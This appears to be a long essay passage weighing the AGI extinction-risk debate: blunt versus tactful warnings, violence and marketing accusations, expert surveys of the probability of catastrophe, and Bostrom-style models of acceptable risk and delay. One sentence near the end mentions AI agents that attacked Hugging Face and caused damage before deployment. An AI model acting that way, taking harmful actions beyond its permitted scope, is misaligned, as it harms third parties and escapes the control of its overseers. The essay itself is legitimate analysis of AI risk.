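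The figure may exaggerate overall progress. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The article also mentions that Anthropic had gone public by then.

None of this proves that Amodei was insincere. Most of the acceleration came before his essay, and METR finished its work less than seven weeks later. But someone who says that the next year or two are precious is in an awkward position if his own company is moving at double speed. He can reply that Anthropic would lose its influence if it slowed down and the others did not. He could give the same reply next year, so it can justify the company only if Anthropic also says how large a lead would be enough and what it would do with that lead.

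Outsiders can't easily check how fast the company is going either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers a roadmap for going faster. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's result about information lends him some support, since rivals who learn how close they are may race harder. But the evaluators were supposed to spare the public from having to take the careful company's word, and because of the redactions the public still has to do so for much of what the company is doing.

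## Whether blunt warnings help or harm: the arguments

Amodei, who has to keep dealing with his competitors, used measured language when he asked them to slow down. Yudkowsky and Soares put "Everyone Dies" in the title of their book. They and Amodei disagree about how large the danger is, but people who agree on that also disagree about how to talk about it. Someone who accepts the Scary Idea may still think it unwise to say so bluntly, because frightened or insulted listeners may do the opposite of what he hopes. Critics of the idea may want believers to state it as plainly as possible so that they can answer it. Goertzel wanted this in 2012, when he asked the Singularity Institute to defend the claim in public or give it up.

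### Why some believers prefer restraint

In July 2010 James Hughes, a sociologist who ran the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, accused the Singularity Institute's circle of not acting on its beliefs. On a mailing list about existential risk, he marvelled that people who were 75 per cent certain AI would annihilate humanity invited its builders to their conferences and gave them standing ovations, when they might have been waging a "desperate politico-military struggle" against the research.

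A reader copied his remarks into the LessWrong thread *Ben Goertzel* that October. One commenter replied that a campaign to ban a harmful activity can do more harm than the activity itself. The commenter argued that a campaign would antagonise the academics and companies with the most power to reduce the risk, and discredit the whole idea of safety measures. The commenter preferred improving the academic analysis and funding safety work.

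This argument was stronger in 2010 than it is now. Hardly any politicians had heard of AGI then, so people worried about it could hope to win over almost no one but researchers. Today governments can also act, and legislators may listen to someone who offends a laboratory. But the laboratories still employ many of the people who do safety research, and only the laboratories can immediately change how they train their models.

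*Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), a LessWrong post by a graduate student in pure mathematics, made a related argument about credibility. The student thought many clever acquaintances should take existential risk more seriously. Most who had heard of Yudkowsky did not believe his claims, and the student thought hearing of him had made them less willing to consider the subject.

The post explains this as mental scoring. When listeners hear a claim they can't believe, they mark down the speaker, and then whatever else he supports. Other people avoid the subject so that they won't be associated with the claim. If too many people disbelieve a speaker, he therefore raises the risk of extinction by warning about it, even if everything he says is true.

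However, the student's main example was a remark about who could replace Yudkowsky, not a warning about AI. Yudkowsky had said that if a meteorite hit him, Michael Vassar would take over "seeing the planet through to safety", and a colleague would watch for another Yudkowsky who could take over the project, though he knew of nobody at the time who could. People easily hear this as a claim to be more important than nearly everyone else alive. That reaction is a good reason for speakers to be modest about themselves, but a weaker reason to be vague about the danger. The student's evidence also came mostly from acquaintances.

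The student wanted donors to withhold money until the Institute made its staff more careful about such claims. Carl Shulman, who later co-authored the race model, thought the Institute's effect on interest in existential risk was positive overall. Vassar, as the student understood him, thought anyone put off by such remarks was too irrational to be worth recruiting. If so, he was too hard on them, because nobody has time to examine every prediction of doom, and it is sensible to ignore those from people who sound like cranks. In 2014 the student added a note saying that the post had relied on a somewhat unrepresentative picture of the Institute and that its criticisms no longer applied.

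Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, considered how blunt warnings affect AI researchers in *On the Promotion of Safe and Socially Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2017). He distinguished extrinsic measures, which use rules or incentives to make researchers build beneficial AI whether or not they want to, from intrinsic measures, which make them want to. He thought researchers' own motivation mattered at least as much as the rules, partly because it can decide whether a rule succeeds. For example, an engineer who feels insulted by a safety rule will look for loopholes instead of hazards the rule missed.

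Outside pressure can weaken the motive it is meant to strengthen. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini published an example in 2000. Six day-care centres in Haifa began to fine parents who collected their children late, and late arrivals roughly doubled. Parents had apparently felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting, and now they felt they were paying for a service. They went on arriving late after the centres dropped the fine. An accusation may have a similar effect on a researcher, because if people will call him reckless however careful he is, taking care won't improve their opinion of him.

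Baum's argument is a stronger case against contempt than against alarm, because a critic can tell a researcher that his work is dangerous while plainly respecting him. Motivation also matters less where competition is the main problem. If Benton is right about the race, many people at the frontier developers already want to be more careful, but they need a rule that also binds their rivals.

Goertzel (2025) thinks blunt warnings are dangerous. He fears that "fear-mongering" will drive AGI development underground, into the hands of the least scrupulous people, or lead to regulation that gives a small elite control of it. He adds that predicting doom could bring it about by leaving the field to people who don't care about safety. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* argues similarly that a ban in the West would only move the research to less regulated places.

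A small team might well hide a project like the one Goertzel planned in 2010. Today's leading models need data centres that use as much electricity as a city, and those are much harder to hide. Campaigners for a ban usually want it to cover China as well. The risk of handing control to an elite is more realistic, since a government that licenses only a few companies makes those companies very powerful. But this is an objection to one kind of law, and someone can warn of extinction without supporting that kind of law.

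Goertzel's best argument is that blunt warnings can be self-fulfilling. Suppose a hundred engineers hear that their work may kill everyone, and the twenty most conscientious resign. If the company replaces them with people who were never worried, it will be less careful. The warning then does harm unless the twenty achieve more from outside, as Benton hopes to do at METR, or their departure persuades the company or a government to change course.

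Goertzel also complains that talk of doom distracts people from the years between early AGI and superintelligence. He thinks that mass unemployment in countries too poor to pay a basic income could lead to global terrorism and fascist crackdowns during those years. This prediction is frightening too, and he evidently believes that stating it plainly does some good.

### Why others prefer candour

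Softening a warning can change what it means. A minister who hears that advanced AI has "downside risks" might reasonably commission a report. If she hears that it may well kill everyone within ten years, she has to consider whether to stop it. A speaker who believes the stronger claim but tells her only the weaker one has misled her, even though he has said nothing false.

In 2012, the Singularity Institute's published paper claimed much less than its people did in conversation. This restraint made the Institute sound more respectable, but readers could not tell from the paper how frightened many people at the Institute were, and critics could not test the stronger claim.

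The campaign group ControlAI was advised to talk about current issues instead of extinction. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, writes that this advice was wrong. In little more than a year, the group briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 of them supported its campaign, which refers openly to extinction and superintelligence. This is good evidence that blunt language does not always put politicians off. It is weaker evidence that blunt language persuades them better than mild language. Showing that would require a comparison with similar lawmakers who heard a milder version. Lawmakers who accept a briefing are also probably more open to the message than those who decline, and politicians risk little by adding their names to a campaign.

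Yudkowsky's best-known blunt warning was an article in TIME in March 2023. More than a thousand people had just signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He wrote that he had not signed because it asked for too little. He thought building a superhuman AI under anything like current conditions would most likely kill "literally everyone on Earth". He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He also wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike and to accept some risk of nuclear war to enforce the ban. When a reporter asked the White House press secretary about the article the next day, people in the room laughed.

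He could have asked for a treaty without saying how it would be enforced, as people usually do when they ask for a new law. Many readers remembered only the airstrikes. But governments back weapons treaties with the threat of force, and a reader who would support the treaty but not its enforcement ought to discover that before supporting it. A different weakness of the article is that it had room for only a sketch of why a superintelligence would kill anyone, so newcomers read an extreme proposal before they had much reason to believe in the danger.

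In May 2024 MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, published a communications strategy that made bluntness its policy. MIRI wanted to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. It feared that the usual political compromises would weaken any bill meant to keep humanity alive until the bill could no longer do so, so it wanted politicians to understand the danger for themselves. It also thought that audiences notice attempts to manage them, so it would be "direct and blunt and honest".

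The argument about compromise depends on how large the danger is and how it arises. If the first superintelligence will kill everyone, a treaty that stops nine companies out of ten still leaves the tenth free to build one. If the risk is 5 per cent and falls as companies take more care, achieving half of what MIRI wants might remove much of it. Someone who holds the second view has more reason to bargain and to stay on speaking terms with the companies.

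Soares wrote in 2025 that people also judge a claim by the speaker's manner. If an adviser seems embarrassed to mention extinction, the official listening will conclude that it is an embarrassing thing to believe. The official is more likely to take it seriously if the adviser presents it as a serious concern that many scientists share. This reverses the graduate student's point about credibility, since Soares thinks that excessive caution can also make a speaker sound unreliable. Both may be right about different listeners, and each was generalising from people they had met.

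AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, a 2022 essay by the researcher Katja Grace, addresses the fear of seeming unfriendly. Grace thought that people worried about AI had given far too little thought to slowing it down. She used the phrase broadly, to include investors losing interest in AI, researchers moving from the most dangerous projects to safer ones, and researchers agreeing not to build certain systems until they were confident those systems were safe. Most such measures are ordinary, but some of the people around her thought it uncooperative to push for them, because AI researchers were their colleagues and often their friends.

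Grace accepted that researchers might respond badly, which is a practical reason for tact. But calling the request a betrayal assumes that the builders are entitled to go ahead and that everyone else is obliged not to interfere. If anybody is failing to cooperate, she argued, it is the people who build machines that may destroy the world. Her argument helps distinguish tact, which is criticising a laboratory gently because gentleness works, from deference, which is feeling that one has no right to criticise it. Critics can find it hard to tell which of the two motivates them, especially researchers who may one day want a job at the laboratory or access to its unreleased models.

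Another argument for candour does not depend on its effects. In a survey published in 1961, about 90 per cent of doctors at a Chicago hospital said they preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer, because they wanted to spare them distress. A similar survey in the late 1970s found that nearly all doctors preferred to tell. Doctors had largely come to accept that patients have a right to know about their own lives, even if the knowledge makes them miserable. People who may die because of AGI seem to have a similar right.

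A doctor, however, usually knows whether the patient has cancer. When the BBC asked the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton about a 10 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity, he called the figure not unreasonable but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) quotes both parts of his answer, and the public is entitled to both, because a blunt warning that hides the uncertainty is no more candid than a statement that hides the danger.

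### Comparisons with murder

A person can warn bluntly about the danger without criticizing the people who cause it. The heads of the leading companies could sign the 2023 statement about extinction because it blamed nobody and did not ask them to stop. This also made the statement easy to ignore, but it did more to make extinction a respectable subject than any insult could have.

The remark that Goertzel was "committing the Holocaust" by going ahead without complete certainty equates any chance of disaster, however small, with the disaster itself. A defender could reply that a one-in-a-thousand risk to the nearly seven billion people alive in 2010 comes to almost seven million expected deaths, more than the about six million Jews the Nazis murdered. That is a serious argument for caution, but it does not justify comparing someone who hopes to cure diseases with people who set out to exterminate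 others.

Goertzel's half-joking reply about "killing my grandma" depends on its own assumptions. AGI would have to arrive while she was still alive and cure whatever she was dying of, and no other cure could be available in time. The people who delayed AGI would also have to owe her the cure, even if producing it endangered everyone else.

Both remarks leave the accused with little to say except that he is not a murderer. If someone tells a researcher that his project has a 30 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, he can ask where the figure comes from or argue that it should be 3 per cent, and one of them might change his mind. A comparison to the Holocaust leaves no room to argue about degree. It also makes giving way humiliating, since a researcher who slows down after hearing it appears to admit guilt. "You are risking my life and you have no right to" is just as blunt, but he can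 answer it.

Some campaigners want to make building AGI shameful. They argue that human groups have always used shame to restrain members who endanger the rest, and that people rarely leave well-paid jobs because of a technical argument. Critics object that a tiny group isolates itself by calling everyone else evil. The campaigners reply that they may not be a tiny group, since polls show widespread public concern about AI.

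Shame sometimes works. From 1980, Mothers Against Drunk Driving helped turn an offence that many Americans joked about into a disgrace. But a driver can avoid the shame by taking a taxi home. An engineer who hears that his last ten years of work were evil cannot escape so easily, and he may find it more comfortable to decide that his accusers are hysterical. Shame probably works better on people who are choosing a career than on people who already have one. Even then, it could keep away the people who would have been careful, as Goertzel fears.

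### Whether the warnings encourage violence

Hughes's phrase about a "politico-military struggle" led readers of the 2010 thread to discuss whether belief in existential risk could justify violence. One participant in *Ben Goertzel* wrote that nobody who seriously believes certain people or companies pose existential risks has any argument against "active measures". The commenter who opposed a campaign for a ban had already given several such arguments. This commenter noted that the Unabomber, who killed three people with bombs in a campaign against modern technology, did not slow technology down and brought his cause into disrepute. The commenter argued that an attack on AI researchers would stigmatise the attacker's ideas and lead to impenetrable security around later projects, and that other teams would soon be able to build whatever the victims could have built. In the commenter's view,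 a person who could show that a system was dangerous should go to the police, regulators and politicians.

These arguments are about consequences, so they should persuade even someone who is certain that AGI will kill everyone. They also show that believers who condemn violence need not be insincere, as some suspect, since someone can think a war is catastrophic and still see that shooting a general would not end it. Most believers would add that attacking people is wrong in any case.

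But a frightened or unstable person may not reason this way. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an internal alert about an activist from Stop AI, a protest group. Techdirt, citing a report in Wired, says he had allegedly expressed interest in "causing physical harm to OpenAI employees" and may have tried to get weapons. He had earlier suggested that almost anything he did was justifiable because OpenAI was going to kill every living thing on earth. Stop AI said he had renounced nonviolence, and that it had expelled him and alerted the police.

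City Journal blames Stop AI's language, although the group says it is committed to nonviolence. Since April 2024 the group had held regular protests under the slogan "Stop AI or We're All Going to Die". At one protest, someone dressed as a robot with OpenAI's logo pretended to shoot a handcuffed man in the head. On its website, the group called for a ban to prevent extinction "in 1-3 years", and the activist said on a podcast that members did not care about their criminal records because everyone would soon be dead.

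One case cannot show that the slogans caused the alleged threat. People who become violent attach themselves to many causes, and thousands of others heard the same slogans without threatening anyone. The remark about criminal records does suggest one way a warning could be dangerous. A person who expects to be dead in three years has less to fear from prison. A speaker who names a short deadline without good evidence weakens an ordinary reason for restraint and will also lose credibility when the deadline passes.

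The more people a warning reaches, the more likely it is that someone will react with violence. Coxon's posts reached 100 million people. If one person in ten million reacted violently, to use an invented rate, that would be ten people. The same applies to any grave warning, including true ones about climate change or a dangerous vaccine. Few people would want scientists to keep quiet for this reason, but it is fair to expect care. A campaigner can describe the danger to everyone without calling particular engineers murderers, and can tell frightened people what they can lawfully do.

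Yudkowsky's article in TIME described airstrikes by governments, so critics who read it as an invitation to vigilantes were mistaken. He later explained that he wanted states to enforce a treaty, and that he did not support violence by individuals, which he said would not work. Still, a writer who mentions airstrikes in a short magazine article can expect some readers to miss the distinction.

### Whether the warnings are marketing

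Yudkowsky was warning about AGI long before there was much money in it. When companies that sold AI began to give similar warnings, people asked what they stood to gain. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) describes the public debate as a battle between factions. Some fear distant dangers that sound like science fiction, some are alarmed by what chatbots and fake videos are already doing, and some are "motivated by potential business revenue".

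A company might frighten its customers on purpose, because a machine powerful enough to end the world should also be powerful enough to do useful work for them. OpenAI attracted this suspicion as early as February 2019, when it held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Critics called the decision a publicity stunt. OpenAI released the full model that November, and no disaster followed. These events are consistent with a publicity stunt, but also with a cautious company that waited for evidence and then changed its mind.

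Critics also suspect that the companies want regulation that only they can afford. In October 2025 Trump's adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry gets control of the rules meant to restrain it. Hiring fifty people to fill in safety forms is feasible for a company with ten thousand employees but not for a start-up with twelve.

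The details of a proposed law are a better guide than the tone of a warning to whether AI companies are using safety fears to hold back small competitors. California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed in 2025, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It therefore burdens Anthropic and largely spares start-ups, which does not fit the accusation well. A law requiring every developer to get a licence before training a model would fit it much better.

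Goertzel fears regulatory capture as much as Sacks does, but he does not think Yudkowsky is aiming for it. He has "no doubt" that Yudkowsky believes his message. Sincere warnings can still serve somebody else's interests. The economist Bruce Yandle described this pattern in 1983 with the example of laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported them on moral grounds, and bootleggers because they sold more when the shops were shut. The bootleggers' profits did not make the Baptists insincere or show whether Sunday drinking was harmful.

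Samrat X and Sharma make the same point about the executives who called for a slowdown in September 2026. They say the argument has divided people into those who think AI may kill us all, those who think the executives are fooling us all, and those who don't know. They propose a fourth camp for people who suspect both that the executives may be trying to fool us and that AI may kill us. A tobacco company might have exaggerated the dangers of a rival's cigarettes to sell its own, but the rival's cigarettes would still have caused cancer.

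President Trump's claim of a "hoax" is much stronger, because a hoax requires people who know the story is false. Those people would have to include fierce competitors who agree about little else, as well as Coxon, who gave up his Anthropic shares, and Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to talk freely about the dangers. Samrat X and Sharma quote Amodei's response to Coxon: "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Amodei's agreement is weaker evidence of sincerity than Coxon's departure, since Amodei kept his company and his shares.

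The departures are evidence against the idea that the fear was invented for marketing, but sincerity does not make the warnings true. Sincere people have predicted the end of the world many times, and everyone who works at a laboratory hears the same arguments from the same colleagues. Whether experts have a motive to exaggerate matters to listeners who rely on their word, but a listener who has worked through Yudkowsky's argument about training can judge it without considering who profits.

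Most people have to rely on the word of others, so they look at how the speakers behave. Hughes did this in 2010, when he noticed that people who feared annihilation were applauding the researchers who might cause it. The public now watches executives warn of extinction and then announce a new model, and may reasonably wonder how worried they are. Executives have to give something up to be believed, so Anthropic's decision to delay a large training run is better evidence of its sincerity than anything in Amodei's essay.

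## How likely catastrophe is, and how much risk would make building wrong

Anyone who condemns the builders of AGI needs an estimate of the chance that their work ends in catastrophe, and a limit on how high that chance may acceptably be. Building is wrong if the chance exceeds the limit. Most of the public argument is about the chance, but the proposed limits vary more widely. Estimates of the chance mostly fall between 1 and 50 per cent, whereas the limits discussed below run from about one in a million to 97 per cent.

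### What AI researchers estimate

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Some of them estimated the chance of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median estimate was 5 per cent, but the mean was 16.2 per cent because a minority gave very high figures. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more.

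AI Impacts published the next round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, although the researchers had answered in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results, says that AI Impacts emailed 19,874 people. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 remained after it removed those it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the same question was now 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the answers were 1 per cent or lower and another quarter were 25 per cent or higher.

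The median doubled from 5 to 10 per cent in fourteen months, but the mean rose by only two points, so researchers had probably not become twice as worried. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a few changed answers can move the median straight from 5 to 10. Across the three versions of the question in the 2024 round, 51 per cent of respondents gave an answer of at least 10 per cent. If two in every hundred had said 5 instead of 10, the median would have been below 10.

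Aaron Scher of MIRI therefore cited the latest figure correctly when he told TVW in November 2026 that the median view was "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". But the question also covers outcomes in which people survive and permanently lose control of their future, so the figure for extinction alone may well be lower. Scher also added "if we keep building it", which the question did not ask researchers to assume. A commenter on Hanania's post pointed out that some of the optimists must expect governments to ban or curb the technology. A researcher who says 5 per cent for that reason would give a higher figure if he knew that governments would not intervene, so his 5 per cent is not an argument against intervening.

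The wording of a question also changes the answers more than it should. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some respondents specifically about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans being unable to control advanced AI. This cannot be more likely than extinction or disempowerment from AI in general, yet the median estimate was 10 per cent for the narrower question and 5 per cent for the broader one, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Different people answered each version, so part of the gap may be chance. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such framing effects are common in expert surveys, and there is a large one in the 2024 round. Researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but did not give them an even chance of being able to automate every occupation until 2098.

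Estimates also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50 per cent when almost the same question was put to people who had chosen to attend a public event on AI risk at Harvard. AI Impacts reduces this problem by inviting people based on their publications rather than their interest in the subject, and in 2023 most of the groups it could compare replied at similar rates. Still, nine in ten of the people it emailed for the latest round never answered, so their views are unknown. AI Impacts also believes that the sample has too few researchers from frontier developers, because those companies now publish less.

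Severin Field surveyed 111 experts for *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found two rough camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. The least worried tended to know least about safety research. Only 21 per cent of the 111 had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that almost any goal gives a system reason to acquire resources. So some low estimates of risk probably come from people who have never heard the main argument for a high one. But people who fear AI are also more likely to read about its dangers, so unfamiliarity may be a result of not worrying rather than the cause.

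### What insiders and forecasters estimate

Estimates from people who have worked at the frontier developers are often higher. Besides Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives about 50 per cent from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and a reported 70 per cent from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10 per cent, which he considers absurdly high. Averaging these figures would make no sense, because Hubinger was talking about the next decade, Williams about the next three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown, and Irving gave no period.

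Irving and Nanda gave their estimates in interviews with Palisade Research, a non-profit that largely agrees with Coxon. Palisade admits that its interviewees are not representative. It approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were most likely to accept, and members of safety teams are over-represented. The interviewees probably know the newest systems better than most of the people who answered AI Impacts' surveys, but the surveys are a better guide to what the field as a whole believes.

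Experienced forecasters have given much lower figures. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, specialists put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3 per cent, the figure quoted in IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38 per cent. The two groups argued for months and hardly changed each other's minds. Both later turned out to have underestimated how fast AI would improve, the superforecasters by more, so their good record elsewhere may not carry over to AI.

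Some headline figures refer to a much smaller catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk. The experts judged 18 of these risks more than 10 per cent likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses (which one bad hurricane can cause), or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

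Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to predictions of doom in general. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes her as saying that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. She is right that these probabilities are not measurements. An insurer can check a 1 per cent estimate of a house's chance of burning down against thousands of other houses. There are no earlier AGIs to check an estimate of catastrophe against, and humanity's survival would not show that an estimate of 10 per cent was wrong.

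*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models a question from AI Impacts' survey. Their 10% estimate agrees with that of the survey's respondents, but it isn't independent evidence, because the models learned from what people have written, quite possibly including reports of the survey.

The surveys show that there is no consensus among AI researchers that the danger is negligible, but they cannot establish that the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent rather than 2 or 30.

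They also contain evidence that people who think the danger is real can be willing to live with it. Portfolio reports that when AI Impacts asked researchers which pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose a faster pace, 29 per cent the current one and 34 per cent a slower one. Half the sample gave extinction or something like it a chance of at least 10 per cent, so quite a few of those researchers evidently did not regard a 10 per cent risk as a reason to slow down. They may have doubted that a slower pace would make AI safer, or thought the benefits worth the risk.

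### From one in a million to 97 per cent

In 2010, a commenter in the LessWrong thread *Ben Goertzel* argued that even someone who thinks the worriers are almost certainly wrong should want work on AGI to stop. The commenter assumed that continuing gains 1 unit of value if it goes well, that extinction loses 1,000,000 units, and that the chance of extinction is 1 per cent. The expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its chance, is then 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000,000, or about −9,999. For a sceptic who gives this forecast only a 1 per cent chance of being right and otherwise expects success, the expected value is still negative, at 0.01 × (−9,999) + 0.99 × 1, or about −99.

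Many readers distrust arguments of this kind, and LessWrong users call the worst of them Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment that Yudkowsky described in 2007. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill a vast number of people if he doesn't get it. He is almost certainly lying. But if the number of people he threatens grows faster than your disbelief, he can always name a number large enough that the expected loss from refusing exceeds five dollars. Someone who always acts on such calculations can therefore be exploited by anyone who makes an extreme enough threat.

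Another participant in the thread raised a similar but more respectable argument, the economist Martin Weitzman's "dismal theorem" about climate change. Weitzman showed that if the chance of extreme warming shrinks too slowly as it gets worse, the expected loss can be infinite, and a society should then give up almost anything to avoid it. An obvious objection is that the same reasoning may apply to asteroids, engineered diseases and much else, and no society can spend everything it has on each of them.

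The usual reply on AGI is that 1 per cent is not a tiny probability. People insure their houses against fire although the chance of one in any given year is well below 1 per cent, and this is not considered a case of Pascal's mugging. Even the sceptic's 1 per cent of 1 per cent is one in 10,000, a size of risk that safety engineers deal with routinely. The mugger also wins only because he can raise the stakes whenever his victim doubts him, whereas the stakes in the commenter's sum are fixed. If the sceptic discounts the forecast by a factor of 100 twice more, the chance falls to one in 100 million and the expected loss to a hundredth of a unit, which is low enough for the sum to favour going ahead.

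The sum is weak because its answer depends almost entirely on two invented figures, 1 and 1,000,000. If success gains G and extinction loses L, building breaks even when the chance of extinction is G/(G + L). With the commenter's figures, that chance is about one in a million. The figures imply that the benefits of AGI are worth a millionth of what extinction would destroy, which might be fair if AGI meant a better search engine, but not if it meant a cure for every disease.

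Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years on average. Each person would then gain 1,360 years from success and lose 40 from extinction, so building superintelligence would break even, in expected years of life, at a 1,360/1,400 chance of extinction, or about 97 per cent. If success raised the average to only 60 years, the break-even chance would be 33 per cent.

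Bostrom concludes that developing superintelligence is like risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, not like Russian roulette. The comparison is imperfect because a patient can refuse surgery. On his figures, a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe is easily worth taking. But those figures would not justify building a superintelligence now if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that it would almost certainly kill everyone.

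The 97 per cent figure assumes that the 1,400th year of life is worth as much as next year. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, and he allows for this in later versions of the model. If people valued 1,400 years only four times as much as 40, the break-even risk would fall to 75 per cent.

The 97 per cent limit depends even more on counting only people who are alive today. Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* counted everyone who might ever live, and argued that on a utilitarian view, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. That is compatible with his *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, because the two papers answer different questions, but a reader who thinks it matters whether humanity has a future cannot take 97 per cent as the limit. When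 Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he advised readers not to fixate on its numbers and said that a full judgement would have to include other important factors.

### What a year's delay costs

Whether to wait another year before building AGI is a more useful question than whether to build it now or never, which is seldom the choice. Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually.

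About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or 0.7 per cent. Suppose that AGI would prevent all these deaths from the day it arrived. If we count only people now alive, a year's delay would then mean 60 million more deaths. But it would also give safety researchers a year to make extinction less likely, and each percentage point they took off the risk would save 82 million lives in expectation. The delay would save as many lives as it lost if it cut the risk by about 0.7 percentage points.

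The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Cut in extinction risk needed to justify a year's delay |
|---|---|
| As above | 0.73 points |
| AGI would prevent only half the deaths | 0.37 points |
| A typical death costs 10 years of life, and extinction costs 40 years per person | 0.18 points |
| Ten times as many people count, because future generations do too | 0.07 points |
| Each year of delay adds a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction from another cause | 0.83 points |

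The third row takes into account that most people who die in a given year are old. Bostrom would reject it, because a superintelligence that could reverse ageing would give an 85-year-old as much extra life as a child. The last row comes from an argument in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022). A superintelligence might protect humanity from other dangers, such as engineered diseases, so delay leaves people exposed to them for longer. McAleese concludes that delay tends to reduce total risk when the risk from AI is large compared with the others. He also warns that computing hardware may keep improving during a delay, which could make AGI more dangerous when it arrives.

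On the assumptions in the first row, whether a year's delay is worthwhile depends heavily on the estimated probability of catastrophe. If the risk is 10 per cent and a year of research removes a tenth of it, the risk falls by one percentage point and the delay is worthwhile. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent cannot justify the delay unless they also count future generations, because even if the research removed the whole risk, the delay would cause more deaths than it prevented.

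Early years of research will probably remove more danger than later ones, so the best plan is to wait until another year's delay would do more harm than good. Suppose the risk starts at 20 per cent and researchers remove a fifth of what is left each year. The risk falls by 4 percentage points in the first year, 3.2 in the second, 0.84 in the eighth and 0.67 in the ninth. If the break-even point is 0.73 and the yearly number of deaths stays constant, it makes sense to wait eight years.

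Bostrom's basic model gives a shorter delay because it assumes a higher death rate. To get an average of 40 remaining years, he gives everybody the same one-in-40 chance of dying each year. That 2.5 per cent is more than three times the real death rate, because most people now alive will die decades from now. A year's delay then has to cut the risk by 2.5 percentage points to break even, so the example gives a delay of three years instead of eight. His preference for short delays therefore comes partly from a simplification that exaggerates how many people would die while they waited.

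Bostrom's advice about when to wait depends less on that figure. Researchers will learn fastest about the safety of an AGI once they have one to study, so for many settings of the model he recommends moving quickly until AGI is ready and then pausing, often for months or a few years, before deploying it fully. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But the pause would come when the reward was closest and the pressure from rivals was greatest. It would also come too late if the system did its damage before anyone deployed it, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

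Bostrom adds that the best date for AGI differs from person to person. People who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early AGI and less to lose than the young and comfortable, who can more easily wait. Most of the engineers now building AGI are young and very well paid, so self-interest alone should put them among those more willing to wait.

### The limits that regulators set elsewhere

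Regulators of dangerous industries usually start from a limit on risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a guideline of no more than one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has said that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable above one in 5,000 a year.

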